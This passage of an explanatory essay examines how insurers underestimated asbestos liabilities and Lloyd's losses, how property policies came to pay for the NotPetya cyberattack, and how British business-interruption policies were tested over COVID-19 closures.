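An actuary can estimate what last year's car accidents will eventually cost by assuming that the claims will grow as those from earlier years did. Asbestos claims had no such pattern, because their timing depended on when workers sued rather than when the insurer sold the policy. Claims on policies from 1955 and 1975 began to arrive at about the same time.

Cross and Doucette, in *Measurement of Asbestos Bodily Injury Liabilities* (1997), describe an alternative. The actuary forecasts all the claims that each asbestos company will face, spreads the cost over the years in which the company had insurance, and works out how much falls on a particular insurer's policies. The first step comes down to four inputs:

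Cost of claims = people exposed × share who become ill × share of those who sue × cost per claim

Suppose 20 million people worked with asbestos, 5% of them develop a related condition, 30% of those sue, and each claim costs $100,000. The total is $30 billion. If 30 million people worked with asbestos, the same 5% become ill, 45% of those sue, and each claim costs $120,000, the total is $81 billion. The bill nearly triples, although none of the three changed inputs rises by more than half.

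Actuaries underestimated all four inputs, especially the number of people exposed. After Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, a trust took over paying its claimants, and the first study for the trust assumed that 18 to 20 million workers had been exposed to asbestos. Many experts in the late 1980s and early 1990s thought the number was about 28 million. By 2001, according to Milliman, the trust believed it was more than 80 million, or more than 100 million if it included industries whose workers had not yet filed claims. The added workers had probably inhaled less dust on average, so a fivefold increase in the number exposed did not mean five times as much disease, but many more people could sue.

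To estimate disease rates, actuaries relied on studies of insulation workers. Cross and Doucette show three curves that actuaries used for mesothelioma, each relating a worker's risk of dying from the disease to the time since first exposure to asbestos. Mesothelioma generally appears 15 to 50 years after that exposure. In the 1980s, William Nicholson, a professor at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, used this kind of evidence to predict when US cases would decline. Cases did not decline when he predicted, but Carrier Management (2015) reported that insurers were still using the predicted decline in their models. One reason for the error is that people were living longer, which gave the disease more time to develop.

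Hartley, Wilt and Sirgo (2015), in *The Third Wave of Asbestos Liabilities*, replaced Nicholson's forecast with a curve fitted to actual case numbers. They concluded that US insurers needed $7 billion to $13 billion for mesothelioma claims on top of $19.4 billion in existing reserves. This estimate depends on their assumption that each claim would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million, but AM Best raised its own estimate by $15 billion the following year.

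The share of people who would sue was harder to forecast because it depended more on lawyers than on medicine. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that some defendants received 50,000 to 60,000 new claims in a year around 2000, up from about 20,000 a year in the early to mid-1990s. *Overview of Asbestos Claims Issues and Trends* (Biggs, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2007) reports that about 90% of claims to the Manville trust from 1998 to 2002 were for conditions other than cancer, and that most people with those conditions had no signs of impairment. Lawyers found many of these claimants through advertising and mass X-ray screenings, so even a perfect forecast of asbestos disease would have missed them.

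Filings could also fall quickly. The Manville trust received nearly 90,000 US claims in 2003, when it changed its payment rules, and far fewer in each of the next three years. New claims in Texas and Mississippi dropped sharply after those states changed their laws. British actuaries also had trouble predicting the number of claims. They had based their 2004 estimate of employers' insurance claims on official projections of mesothelioma deaths, but by 2007 claims and deaths were no longer moving together, according to the *UK Asbestos Working Party update 2020*.

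The cost per claim rose too. People with mesothelioma received well over $500,000 on average in the 1990s, and typically more than $1 million by 2007. Legal expenses varied so much that an industry average was a poor guide to any one company's expenses. Milliman found that defendants' legal costs ranged from less than 10% of the compensation they paid to more than ten times that compensation.

### Bankruptcies and new defendants

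Even with a good forecast of total claims, insurers could have misjudged their share, because the companies paying the claims kept changing. The first defendants were mostly manufacturers and distributors of asbestos products. As they ran out of money, workers' lawyers looked for other companies to sue. From 1982 to 1999, between three and eight companies went bankrupt over asbestos in each three-year period. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) counted 28 such bankruptcies from 2000 to 2002.

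The remaining companies then faced larger demands. Just before the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox went bankrupt, claimants were asking it for 50% more than it had paid for comparable claims, and sometimes 400% more. Lawyers also sued "peripheral" defendants, such as companies that had sold products with asbestos sealed inside or had owned buildings that contained it, including Campbell's Soup, the baby-food maker Gerber and the retailer Sears. By the end of 2002, 730,000 claimants had brought claims against more than 8,400 companies, according to a count by the research institute RAND that Biggs and colleagues cite.

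Bankruptcies could raise insurers' total costs even if workers received no more money. Suppose a worker has a claim worth $600,000 against six manufacturers, each of which would pay $100,000. Three go bankrupt, and their insurers have already paid out their policy limits. The worker's lawyer sues three peripheral companies in place of the bankrupt ones and still collects $600,000. Those companies' insurers now owe $300,000 on policies that nobody had thought of as asbestos policies.

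Companies outside the traditional group of defendants were soon paying most of the bill, about 60% of asbestos spending by one reinsurer's estimate (cited in van Zyl 2002). Forecasters had often left these companies out. Cross and Doucette noted that the group of defendants might expand again, but their model did not allow for companies that nobody had yet identified. They suggested extrapolating from the rate at which new defendants had appeared in the past, which would have been better than assuming there would be none but would probably have missed the surge after 2000.

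In 2001, AM Best expected more losses because of the bankruptcies, the peripheral defendants, and manufacturers' attempts to move old product claims to the parts of their policies with no total limit.

### Paying as they went

When insurers stop selling cover for a risk, their reserve should in principle be enough to pay every remaining claim. If it is, they can pay claims for decades without recording another loss. Insurers who have to add to the reserve are admitting that their earlier estimate was too low.

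US insurers had to add to their asbestos reserves every year. Hartley and colleagues calculated that insurers recorded $49 billion in asbestos losses between 1996 and 2015 but paid $42 billion in claims, so their reserves grew by only $7 billion. From 2009, they paid about $2 billion a year in claims and recorded about as much in new losses. Hartley and colleagues call this "pay-as-you-go", because the insurers were in effect treating asbestos as an annual expense instead of estimating the total they would owe.

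One way to check a reserve is to divide it by the year's payments, which gives the number of years it would last at that rate. Altonji used a benchmark of 11 years for asbestos. Insurers had about nine and a half years' worth at the end of 2009. According to Insurance Journal, AM Best calculated in 2016 that their reserves would run out within eight years. At the end of 2024, they again had about eight years' worth. A lower ratio can be reasonable if payments are about to decline, but insurers had been expecting a decline since the 1980s.

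The shortfall was much larger at the start of the century. AM Best estimated in 2001 that insurers would eventually lose $65 billion to asbestos and had not yet recorded $33 billion of that. Milliman estimated that they would have to pay another $48 billion and had reserves of only $10 billion. Insurers then caught up quickly, recording $8 billion in losses in 2002 alone. The annual figure had fallen to a little over $1 billion by 2008, but it rose again the next year.

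### How Lloyd's of London nearly failed

Much of the American bill fell to foreign insurers. The consultancy Tillinghast estimated in 2001 that US asbestos claims would eventually cost $200 billion, and that non-US insurers would pay 31% of it, slightly more than US insurers. Many of these claims went to Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance. For most of Lloyd's history, the investors were wealthy individuals, known as Names, who had unlimited personal liability for their share of any loss. From the 1950s, Lloyd's syndicates had sold American companies liability policies with no cap on total payouts.

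Lloyd's accounting helped spread the losses far beyond the people who had underwritten the policies. Each syndicate was formally a one-year venture, which usually closed its books after three years by paying a later syndicate to take over its remaining claims. The later syndicate then did the same, so a Name who joined in 1980 could owe money on a policy from 1955. The payment was an insurance premium, but it often left out asbestos, and the newer Names then took on those losses without being paid for them.

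The second was reinsurance. Syndicates often reinsured one another, so a loss that one passed on could come back to it. Suppose Syndicate A owes $10 million, keeps $1 million of the loss and passes $9 million to Syndicate B. B keeps $1 million and passes $8 million to Syndicate C, which keeps $1 million and passes $7 million back to A. The three have now received $34 million in claims from one $10 million loss, and A may owe much more than the $1 million it expected. This spiral was most severe for sudden disasters such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The bills from those disasters arrived at about the same time as the asbestos claims, when many Names could least afford them.

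By 1996, Lloyd's was close to collapse. It survived by separating its old liabilities from its current business. A new company, Equitas, reinsured all the non-life policies that Lloyd's syndicates had sold up to 1992, as Crowell & Moring's *Names no longer need Nytol to sleep easy* explains. Lloyd's could then attract new investors, who would not have to pay the old asbestos claims. The Names remained legally liable if Equitas ran out of money.

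Equitas underestimated asbestos as well. It added about $2.5 billion to its asbestos reserves in the year to March 2000, and about the same the next year. In its first ten years it paid more than £17 billion in claims of all kinds, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Equitas transaction a winner for all parties* (2006).

In 2006, Equitas agreed to pass its liabilities to National Indemnity, an insurer owned by Berkshire Hathaway. Equitas had reserves of $8.7 billion, and National Indemnity promised up to $5.7 billion more if they proved too small (Business Insurance, *Berkshire Hathaway in deal to assume, runoff Equitas liabilities*, 2006). The premium was £358 million, or about $670 million. In 2009, the High Court in London approved a transfer of the old policies to an Equitas company, which freed the Names from liability under them.

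The premium was about 12% of the extra cover, but National Indemnity may have thought the chance of having to pay it all was higher than 12%. It also received Equitas's assets, which it could invest until the claims came due. At a return of 4%, $8.7 billion would earn about $350 million in the first year alone, more than half the premium. National Indemnity could therefore have expected the reserves to fall well short and still have expected to make money.

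### Honest uncertainty or delayed bad news?

Insurers had reasons to delay recording losses. Adding to reserves reduces that year's profit, and AM Best warned in 2001 that insurers with large shortfalls might have their credit ratings cut. But asbestos claims were also very difficult to forecast, and there is evidence for both explanations.

The best evidence that insurers were honestly uncertain is that people without their incentives also underestimated the bill. In 2001, Tillinghast estimated that US insurers would eventually pay $55 billion to $65 billion, AM Best estimated $65 billion, and Milliman estimated $70 billion, all at least $30 billion below AM Best's current estimate. Experts also disagreed about how many people would file claims, with Milliman expecting 1.1 million and the Manville trust nearly 2 million. The consultancies and the rating agency were not entirely independent,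 since insurers are important customers of theirs. But the Manville trust had no insurance business to protect, and its first estimate of the number of claimants was also far too low.

AM Best's pollution estimate fell from $56 billion in 2001 to $42 billion in 2009, then rose to $46 billion. This is some further evidence that insurers and analysts don't always understate old liabilities. If they did, the pollution estimate should have kept rising, as the asbestos estimate did.

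The case that insurers delayed recognizing losses rests on two patterns in their reserves. The first is that they recorded much less than outsiders were already forecasting. In 2001 insurers had recorded $32 billion, while AM Best estimated $65 billion. AM Best's current estimate is $100 billion, so by this rough measure an outside analyst could already see about half of the $68 billion shortfall. Individual insurers could honestly have believed that AM Best was too pessimistic, but it is harder to explain why the whole industry was so far below all three published estimates.

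The corrections were also predictable. An insurer that expects to add $2 billion to its reserve next year should add it now, so an unbiased reserve should turn out too high about as often as too low. But the industry added roughly $2 billion a year from 2009 to 2015. The total was steady partly because it combined many insurers. AIG, for example, added nearly $1.4 billion in 2010, while others added little. Still, if the increases had been real surprises, the industry's total estimate of its losses should have fallen in some of those years, and it did not fall in any of them.

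Insurers also had some choice about which forecast to base their reserves on. Altonji suggested asking each company where its reserve fell within the range of its actuaries' projections, since two insurers with the same claims could pick different points in that range. Hartley and colleagues thought that auditors and regulators might force insurers to update their assumptions, but that shareholders probably would not. A shareholder who plans to sell in two years gains little from an accurate estimate of claims in 2040.

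Uncertainty is probably the main reason forecasts in the 1990s were too low, while incentives better explain why reserves lagged behind the forecasts and why the later corrections were so regular. Most insurers could afford the delay. Altonji saw asbestos as an occasional drag on earnings that was unlikely to bankrupt most of them. Asbestos was more dangerous for companies that had little new business to help pay old claims. Sochurek (2025) cites the failures of Bedivere in 2021 and Arrowood in 2023 as reminders that asbestos and environmental claims can still bankrupt an insurer, decades after the industry stopped selling most of the cover.

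## How did property insurers come to owe for cyberattacks they had not priced?

On June 27, 2017, malware known as NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of computers at companies around the world. Insurers' share of the losses was roughly $3 billion, about nine-tenths of it under policies they had not sold as cyber insurance. Most of these were property policies, which companies buy mainly to cover damage from fires, storms and floods.

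Unlike the asbestos claims, these began to arrive within weeks, on policies that were still in force. Seven months before the attack, a British regulator had clearly warned insurers that their ordinary policies exposed them to cyber losses they had not properly measured or priced.

### How property policies came to cover malware

Property insurers sell two main kinds of policy. A named-perils policy lists the causes of damage it covers, such as fire or theft. An all-risks policy covers physical loss or damage from any cause except those it excludes. When a new cause of damage appears, a company with a named-perils policy usually bears the cost itself, whereas under an all-risks policy the insurer pays unless it foresaw the danger and excluded it.

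The law strengthens this effect. In New Jersey, where the drug company Merck sued its insurers over NotPetya, a policyholder only has to show that its loss falls within the policy's basic terms. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies, and courts interpret exclusions narrowly. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court quoted an earlier ruling that all-risks insurers should expect this and "should have calculated their premiums accordingly".

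An all-risks policy still requires physical loss or damage, and malware can wipe a computer's data while leaving its hardware intact. Business-interruption insurance, which replaces the income a company loses while damage keeps it from operating, has the same requirement. Abraham and Schwarcz (2021, *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal*) note that the standard American form restricts payment when corrupted data causes a shutdown.

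Merck had broader cover. Its policies defined physical damage to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data, coding, program or software". A separate clause covered income lost when Merck's computers failed because of a malicious act directed at the company. The snack maker Mondelez had an even more specific property policy from Zurich. It covered damage to data and software from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction", according to *Mondelez sues Zurich over 100m cyberhack insurance claim* in The Irish Times.

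Insurers usually describe the NotPetya losses as silent coverage, a term that does not quite fit policies that mention corrupted data and malicious code. In an analysis described in Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021), the modelling firm CyberCube, AM Best and the broker Aon call cover "unintended" if the policy does not address cyber risk at all, and "unpriced" if the insurer accepts the risk but charges nothing for it. Merck's and Mondelez's cover looks more unpriced than unintended.

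Some underwriters may have charged a little for the data clauses, but the premiums are not public. An underwriter who was thinking of a failed server or a vengeful employee would have had no reason to charge much, because neither was likely to shut down a company's operations worldwide.

### One accounting program, many claims

In early 2017, attackers broke into the systems of the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses in Ukraine used to send tax information to the government. They hid entry points in the program's updates. A Merck server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically and, like other customers' computers, downloaded the infected ones.

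NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. It encrypted their data, displayed a ransom demand and left the machines unusable. The malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil producer Rosneft. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at more than $500 million, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Grappling with the fifth theatre of warfare*.

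This is accumulation risk in an unfamiliar form. A property insurer tries not to cover too many buildings in the path of one hurricane. But an insurer that had spread its business across drug makers, food companies and shipping lines on several continents could still have had claims from all of them on the same day, because each had an office in Ukraine that used the same accounting software to file taxes. Property underwriters had little reason to ask customers about that software.

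The best estimates of the insured loss come from Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk that tracks what disasters cost the insurance industry. Evans (2018) reported in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* that PCS attributed roughly 90% of the total to silent coverage. Artemis reported in *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* that the estimate of the total later rose to just under $3.3 billion. Nearly all of the silent losses were on property policies, but a few were on unexpected types of policy, such as kidnap-and-ransom insurance.

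PCS may have overestimated the largest claim. It counted $2 billion for Merck: $250 million from its dedicated cyber insurance and $1.75 billion from its property insurance, the most those property policies could pay. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, according to K&L Gates in *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders Focus Turns to Insurers* (2023). Using that figure would reduce the industry's total to a little under $3 billion, and the silent share would still be close to 90%.

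NotPetya caused a total economic loss of about $10 billion, and insurers faced about a third of it, an unusually high share for a cyberattack. The WannaCry malware had caused about $4 billion in damage the month before, but insurers' share was $50 million to $60 million, or about 1.5%. In *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, Verisk attributes the difference mainly to NotPetya's victims, which were larger companies with property insurance that covered business interruption. Two companies accounted for more than 80% of the insured loss.

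### Was NotPetya an act of war?

Merck had 26 property policies, in three layers, that together would pay up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. All of them excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Merck sued in August 2018, and most of the insurers formally denied its claim later that month. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

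Merck's dedicated cyber insurers did not take this position. According to Merck's complaint, as reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they had been paying or had not disputed that they owed the money. Their policies provided about $275 million of cover, according to ProgramBusiness in *Zurich Faces $100M Lawsuit Over Unpaid NotPetya Claim*. The property insurers, which unlike the cyber insurers had not charged for cyber risk, fought a claim about five times as large.

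The property insurers conceded that NotPetya might not be "warlike", but they argued that "hostile" covered any government action that reflected ill will or a desire to harm. Their argument had some logic. War exclusions exist because insurers can't estimate war losses from ordinary experience, as a New Jersey court had explained in an earlier case about Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam. Losses from a government's cyberattack on thousands of companies are hard to estimate for much the same reason.

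The trial court rejected the argument in December 2021. No court had applied a war exclusion to anything similar, and the insurers had kept almost the same wording for years while cyberattacks became more common. The judge reasoned that the insurers could have changed the wording, and since they had not, Merck was entitled to assume that the exclusion meant traditional warfare.

The Appellate Division agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and that an attack on a supplier of commercial accounting software did not qualify, whoever was behind it. The precedents mostly helped Merck. Courts had applied war exclusions to soldiers' injuries from Agent Orange and to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a plane dropped a flare, but both cases involved armed forces fighting a war. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks, if any, the exclusion would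 cover.

By then, many of the insurers had settled. The remaining eight were disputing $699 million, about 40% of Merck's cover, and settled in January 2024. The terms are not public, so outsiders don't know how much the property insurers paid.

Mondelez's case was simpler because it involved only one insurer. NotPetya had disabled 1,700 of the company's servers and 24,000 laptops, and Mondelez put its insured losses at well over $100 million. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Zurich Mondelez case to test cyber insurance*, Zurich at first handled the claim in the usual way and promised a $10 million payment. It later refused to pay, citing a war exclusion very similar to Merck's. Zurich's first response suggests that its claims staff thought the policy covered malware. The companies settled in 2022 without a ruling on the exclusion.

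The insurers might have won in a different court or with slightly different policy wording, but winning would not have shown that their premiums were right, because the war exclusion depends on who launched the attack. If a criminal gang had released the same malware, the insurers would have had no comparable defence, and they had not charged for that possibility either.

### The warnings before the attack

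The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, asked insurers, brokers and modelling firms about cyber risk between October 2015 and June 2016. Chris Moulder, its director of general insurance, sent the results to insurers' chief executives that November. Moulder (2016), *Cyber underwriting risk*, reported "almost universal acknowledgement" that silent coverage could cause losses, but most firms still had no robust way of measuring or managing this risk.

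Property underwriters told the PRA that an attack on industrial targets could produce many claims at once, but they had not widely excluded such attacks. Moulder thought they had done too little work on pricing them. He also found no clear evidence that reinsurers were charging for the risk, so an insurer could not rely on reinsurance prices as a warning. Aviation underwriters were content to provide the cover because they considered the risk minimal or zero.

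Moulder also noted in the letter that as cyberattacks received more publicity, insurers might find it harder to argue that they had never meant all-risks policies to cover such attacks. Five years later, the New Jersey trial judge relied on similar reasoning in the dispute over Merck's claim.

The PRA was less accurate about which types of policy would incur the losses. Moulder gave more prominence to liability policies, including those that cover company directors, than to property. FedEx shareholders did sue the company over its NotPetya losses, and Verisk calculated in 2019 that the case could add more than 30% to the insured total. Later counts of that total have stayed at just over $3 billion, so liability insurers seem to have avoided a large payout.

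Before 2017, property insurers could also have adopted an exclusion like CL380, the standard cyber exclusion that marine insurers already used. Insurers later told the PRA that CL380 kept their silent exposure in energy insurance low.

Competition helps explain why insurers did not exclude cyberattacks. Moulder described falling prices and difficult market conditions, and insurers later blamed pressure from brokers as well as a lack of data and models. An insurer that added an exclusion on its own could lose customers to one that included the cover at no extra charge. Aon made the same point about American insurers in 2021, when some had adopted cyber exclusions and others had not.

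### What insurers changed

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed its formal expectations in November 2016 and published them in July 2017, within weeks of NotPetya. The PRA's *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) suggests three ways to reduce unintended exposure: insurers could charge for the risk and cover it explicitly, exclude it, or cap what they would pay. They could still include cyber cover at no extra premium, but only if the board confirmed that the potential losses had been thoroughly assessed. The PRA also wanted insurers to test themselves against events as rare as one in 200 years.

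Progress was slow. When the PRA surveyed insurers again in May 2018, nearly a year after NotPetya, their estimates of silent exposure in property and several other types of insurance ranged from zero to the full policy limits. For a set of policies like Merck's, that is a range from nothing to $1.75 billion. Sweeney (2019) reported the results in another letter titled *Cyber underwriting risk*. She accepted that some insurers had safer customers or stronger exclusions than others, but attributed much of the spread to different perceptions of the risk.

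Some insurers thought a cyber event could cost them as much as a major American natural catastrophe. Most were confident their reinsurance would cover such an event, but Sweeney found they did not always have evidence for this.

Lloyd's then required its underwriters to explicitly include or exclude cyber losses in every property policy starting on or after January 1, 2020 (Dunn, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*). Liability policies and reinsurance followed in stages until July 2021. By 2022, 97.2% of Lloyd's policies had a clause stating whether they covered cyber losses, according to *Cyber Underwriting* (2022), a presentation by Lloyd's to a US Treasury advisory committee. That figure does not show how many insurers charged for the cover they confirmed.

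Many insurers chose to exclude cyber losses. Abraham and Schwarcz report that the organisation that drafts standard policy forms in the United States required a cyber exclusion on commercial property policies in most states from February 2021. *Cyber Property Damage*, by the broker Lockton, states that most property policies now have one. But the exclusions differ, especially on whether the insurer pays when a computer problem causes a fire.

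The table compares two London clauses, LMA5400 and LMA5401, with an American farm property form that PropertyCasualty360 describes in *FP 10 20 06 25 Cyber Incident Exclusion Analysis* (2025).

| Exclusion | Does the insurer pay if malware destroys data? | If a software fault starts a fire? | If a hacker starts a fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMA5400 | No | Yes | No |
| LMA5401 | No | No | No |
| US farm property form | No | Yes | Yes |

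All three would have excluded most of what Merck and Mondelez claimed for. They would treat an attack that burned down a factory or a grain store very differently.

Lloyd's, whose most widely used war clause dated from 1938, also revised its rules on war. In August 2022, it announced that dedicated cyber policies starting or renewing from March 31, 2023 must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. United Policyholders reports in *Merck's $1.4 billion cyberattack claim* that James Burns of the insurer CFC argued that American victims of NotPetya would still have been covered under this rule, because the attack did not impair the United States that severely.

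### What exposure is left

By 2025 and 2026, property insurers had excluded much of the kind of loss that NotPetya caused, but they still covered some physical damage from cyberattacks, sometimes deliberately. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Guidance Note LMA5668 and LMA5669* (2025) offers clauses that cover terrorism or sabotage carried out by computer if it physically damages insured property. Both clauses cap the payment below the policy's main limit, so an insurer knows the most it can lose.

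Other types of insurance have kept more of the risk. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber Clauses* (2026) lists standard wording for each type, ranging from full exclusion to full cover. For employers' liability, the clause confirms that the insurer will pay. As Moulder had acknowledged, some liability policies can't reasonably exclude cyber losses, because their purpose is to protect directors against whatever shareholders sue them for.

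Abraham and Schwarcz, writing in 2021, were most worried about car and home insurance. Many of these policies had no cyber exclusion because insurers had never received claims for cyberattacks under them. An attacker who disabled a popular car model through its software could damage many vehicles at once, and each owner might have a plausible claim.

CyberCube, AM Best and Aon estimated in 2021 that American commercial property insurers could lose $12.5 billion to unexpected cyber claims in a one-in-100-year event. Of the 579 insurers they tested, 18 would have dropped at least one level on AM Best's measure of financial strength. Only $3 billion of that loss came from catastrophes, and the rest came from ordinary attacks. NotPetya had cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017. The comparison is loose, because NotPetya's losses were worldwide and came before most of the exclusions, but it is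 a reason to doubt that such an event is as rare as the model implied.

### How large was the error?

Insurers could easily afford NotPetya. Verisk noted that without the two largest claims, the attack would have cost insurers about as much as a bad hailstorm in a single American state. The full $3.3 billion is about 3% of AM Best's current estimate of insurers' asbestos losses.

The missing premium on any one policy was probably small too. If Merck's property insurers had charged the 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit that Trout gives as typical for cyber insurance, the extra premium would have been between $0.9 million and $8.8 million a year. Even at the higher amount, it would have taken about 160 years of premiums to cover Merck's claim. Omitting the charge would hardly have changed an insurer's annual results.

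Insurers' more dangerous mistake was giving many companies the same free cover at once. NotPetya mostly entered through software that companies used only because they did business in Ukraine. If it had entered through a program most large companies used, and ten more had lost as much as Merck, their property insurers would have faced another $14 billion in claims.

Johansmeyer (2026), in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, argues that people exaggerate the danger of cyber catastrophes. He estimates that all the major ones from 1998 to 2024 caused about $350 billion in inflation-adjusted economic losses, compared with $636 billion from natural disasters in 2024 alone. The worst year was 2003, and losses have fallen sharply since 2008. Johansmeyer knows the data well because he ran PCS's cyber work when it estimated the NotPetya losses, but he is now a reinsurance broker who wants more investors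 to back cyber insurance. He concedes that the early figures are debatable.

A more recent event supports him. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. It cost insurers at most $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Business in *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*. Although the software was widely used, the failure cost less than NotPetya. But the update did not destroy data, and many property insurers had excluded cyber losses by then.

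The historical record is also a poor guide to what insurers could have owed in 2017. According to Verisk, the Mydoom worm caused $38 billion in economic losses in 2004, but neither it nor any other attack before 2017 had a significant direct effect on insurers. If insurers had owed a third of Mydoom's losses, as they did with NotPetya's, the bill would have been about $12.5 billion. Moulder had warned in 2016 that past claims might not predict future ones because the risk kept changing.

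Even so, only an extraordinary attack could have threatened the whole industry. Abraham and Schwarcz think that $100 billion in insured losses would severely damage it. At NotPetya's ratio of insured to total losses, one attack would have to cause about $300 billion in damage to reach that level, nearly as much as Johansmeyer counts for 27 years. Insurers were probably not close to a general collapse in 2017, but if NotPetya had spread through a more popular program, they might well have owed several times as much, and a few might not have survived.

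They also had time to correct the mistake. Commercial property policies typically last a year, so an insurer that recognised the problem in July 2017 could have stopped providing this cover for free by the following summer. The industry took three or four years, and no comparable attack happened in the meantime.

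## Why were insurers surprised by pandemic business-interruption claims?

In March 2020, governments closed restaurants, theatres and shops to slow the spread of COVID-19, and the owners claimed for their lost income under business-interruption insurance, the same type of cover that had made NotPetya expensive three years earlier. British insurers refused thousands of claims, lost a test case in the Supreme Court, and had paid about £1.7 billion by March 2023. American insurers faced similar claims and won most of the lawsuits.

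Many of the British policies explicitly covered disease, but insurers said they had been thinking of a local outbreak, such as one in a single kitchen or neighbourhood. Many had neither priced nor excluded an outbreak that closed businesses across the country at once.

### What the policies covered

Business-interruption cover normally pays only when physical damage to insured property causes the loss of income, so the basic policy pays nothing when a government closes an undamaged restaurant.

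Some British policies had extensions that did not require property damage. Hamblen and Leggatt (2021) examine one from the insurer RSA in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others*, the main judgment in the test case. It covered interruption following any occurrence, within 25 miles of the business, of a "notifiable disease", which is one that doctors must report to the authorities. The same extension covered the discovery of vermin, defects in the drains, and murder or suicide on the premises. RSA sold the policy to building contractors, landscape gardeners and manufacturers, among others, and would pay for at most three months of losses.

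Other extensions, called prevention-of-access clauses, covered income lost because a public authority stopped people from using the premises, as when police cordon off a street. Hybrid clauses required both an outbreak of disease and an official restriction.

Most small businesses had only basic cover, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator that brought the test case. In a fact sheet on March 18, 2020, the Treasury had told businesses that they could claim if their policies covered both pandemics and government-ordered closure, but that most had not bought such insurance. Flaux and Butcher (2020) quote the fact sheet in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Limited*, the High Court's decision in the case.

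### What insurers charged for disease cover

Insurers maintained that they had charged nothing for pandemic cover. The Association of British Insurers (ABI), their trade body, wrote to small-business owners in May 2020 that the extensions were meant for short closures caused by an employee catching something like typhoid or norovirus. Owners would have paid "many multiples" of their premium for pandemic cover, which specialists at Lloyd's sold separately. The ABI's director general, Huw Evans, also told pub owners, "nor were your members charged for such cover", as Croucher (2020) reported in *Interrupted Biz Cover 'Not Designed' For Crisis, Insurers Say*.

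The policies partly support the ABI's account, although the ABI was defending its members in a dispute over billions of pounds. The FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case*, which sets out the disputed clauses, quotes an MS Amlin policy that listed notifiable-disease cover under the heading "Additional cover – provided as standard". A customer who bought the optional business-interruption section got the disease cover with it. Other insurers charged extra, including Zurich in Ireland, which offered cover for notifiable disease, vermin, defective drains, murder and suicide for an additional premium.

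Some of the limits were also far too low for a long closure. One access clause in the FCA's *Representative sample of policy wordings* paid no more than £25,000 for all losses in a policy period and nothing for incidents shorter than 12 hours. An underwriter who used 12 hours to separate trivial closures from serious ones was probably not considering lockdowns.

The prices of individual extensions are not public, but a simple example shows how much the type of outbreak matters. Suppose a pub earns £20,000 a month after variable costs. If a local outbreak closes it for a week once in 200 years, it loses about £5,000 each time, for an expected loss of £25 a year. If a pandemic closes it for three months once in 100 years, it loses £60,000 each time, for an expected loss of £600 a year. The expected loss from both is £625 a year, 25 times the loss from local outbreaks alone.

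The difference is greater for an insurer with 10,000 such pubs. Local outbreaks lead to about 50 claims in an average year, costing £250,000 in total. If the insurer charges twice the expected loss, it collects £500,000 a year for local outbreaks. In a pandemic, all 10,000 pubs claim at once and the insurer owes £600 million, equal to 1,200 years of those premiums.

The Association of British Insurers (ABI) argued that the extensions' low prices proved they did not cover pandemics. The prices are good evidence of what insurers expected to pay, but not of what the policies covered. English courts interpret a policy according to what a reasonable person would have understood its words to mean, not what either side privately intended.

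The ABI's description also fits some policies better than others. An insurer that promised to pay for the effects of disease anywhere within 25 miles of a customer's premises had agreed to cover much more than norovirus in the customer's kitchen. A 25-mile radius covers about 1,960 square miles, more than three times the area of Greater London.

### How a local clause covered a national lockdown

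The FCA asked the courts to settle the main disputes at once instead of leaving each business to sue. It chose 21 sample policies from eight insurers, but the rulings could affect about 700 types of policy, sold by more than 60 insurers to 370,000 customers. The FCA filed the case on June 9, 2020, the High Court ruled that September, and the Supreme Court gave the final decision on January 15, 2021.

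By March 6, 2020, COVID-19 was a notifiable disease throughout the United Kingdom, so RSA's clause applied to it. The 25-mile radius was the difficulty, because the government had closed pubs everywhere in response to the disease spreading across the country, and would have closed any particular pub whether or not someone nearby was ill.

Ecclesiastical and MS Amlin, two of the insurers, pleaded in their *Defence* that cases inside the radius had to be the specific cause of the interruption. On their reading, a business could claim if an outbreak in its own town led the council to close it, but not if the government closed businesses nationwide.

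The High Court found for policyholders because it read the clause broadly. One case within 25 miles was enough for the policy to cover the effects of the whole outbreak, including cases farther away. The judges, Flaux and Butcher, thought the insurers' reading would leave a policyholder with no effective cover in a wide outbreak, because the policyholder could hardly ever show that local cases had changed the government's response.

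Hamblen and Leggatt rejected that reading and sided with the insurers on this point. They wrote that it would "stand the clause on its head", because a case 100 miles away is plainly not a case within 25 miles. In insurance law, an "occurrence" is something that happens at a particular time and place, so each person's illness was a separate occurrence, and RSA had insured only the effects of those within 25 miles.

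The insurers lost on causation. They relied on the "but for" test, under which one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose the government closes all pubs after 10,000 people fall ill, 50 of them within 25 miles of a certain pub. Without those 50 cases, the government would still have closed the pubs because of the other 9,950, so under this test the local cases did not cause the closure.

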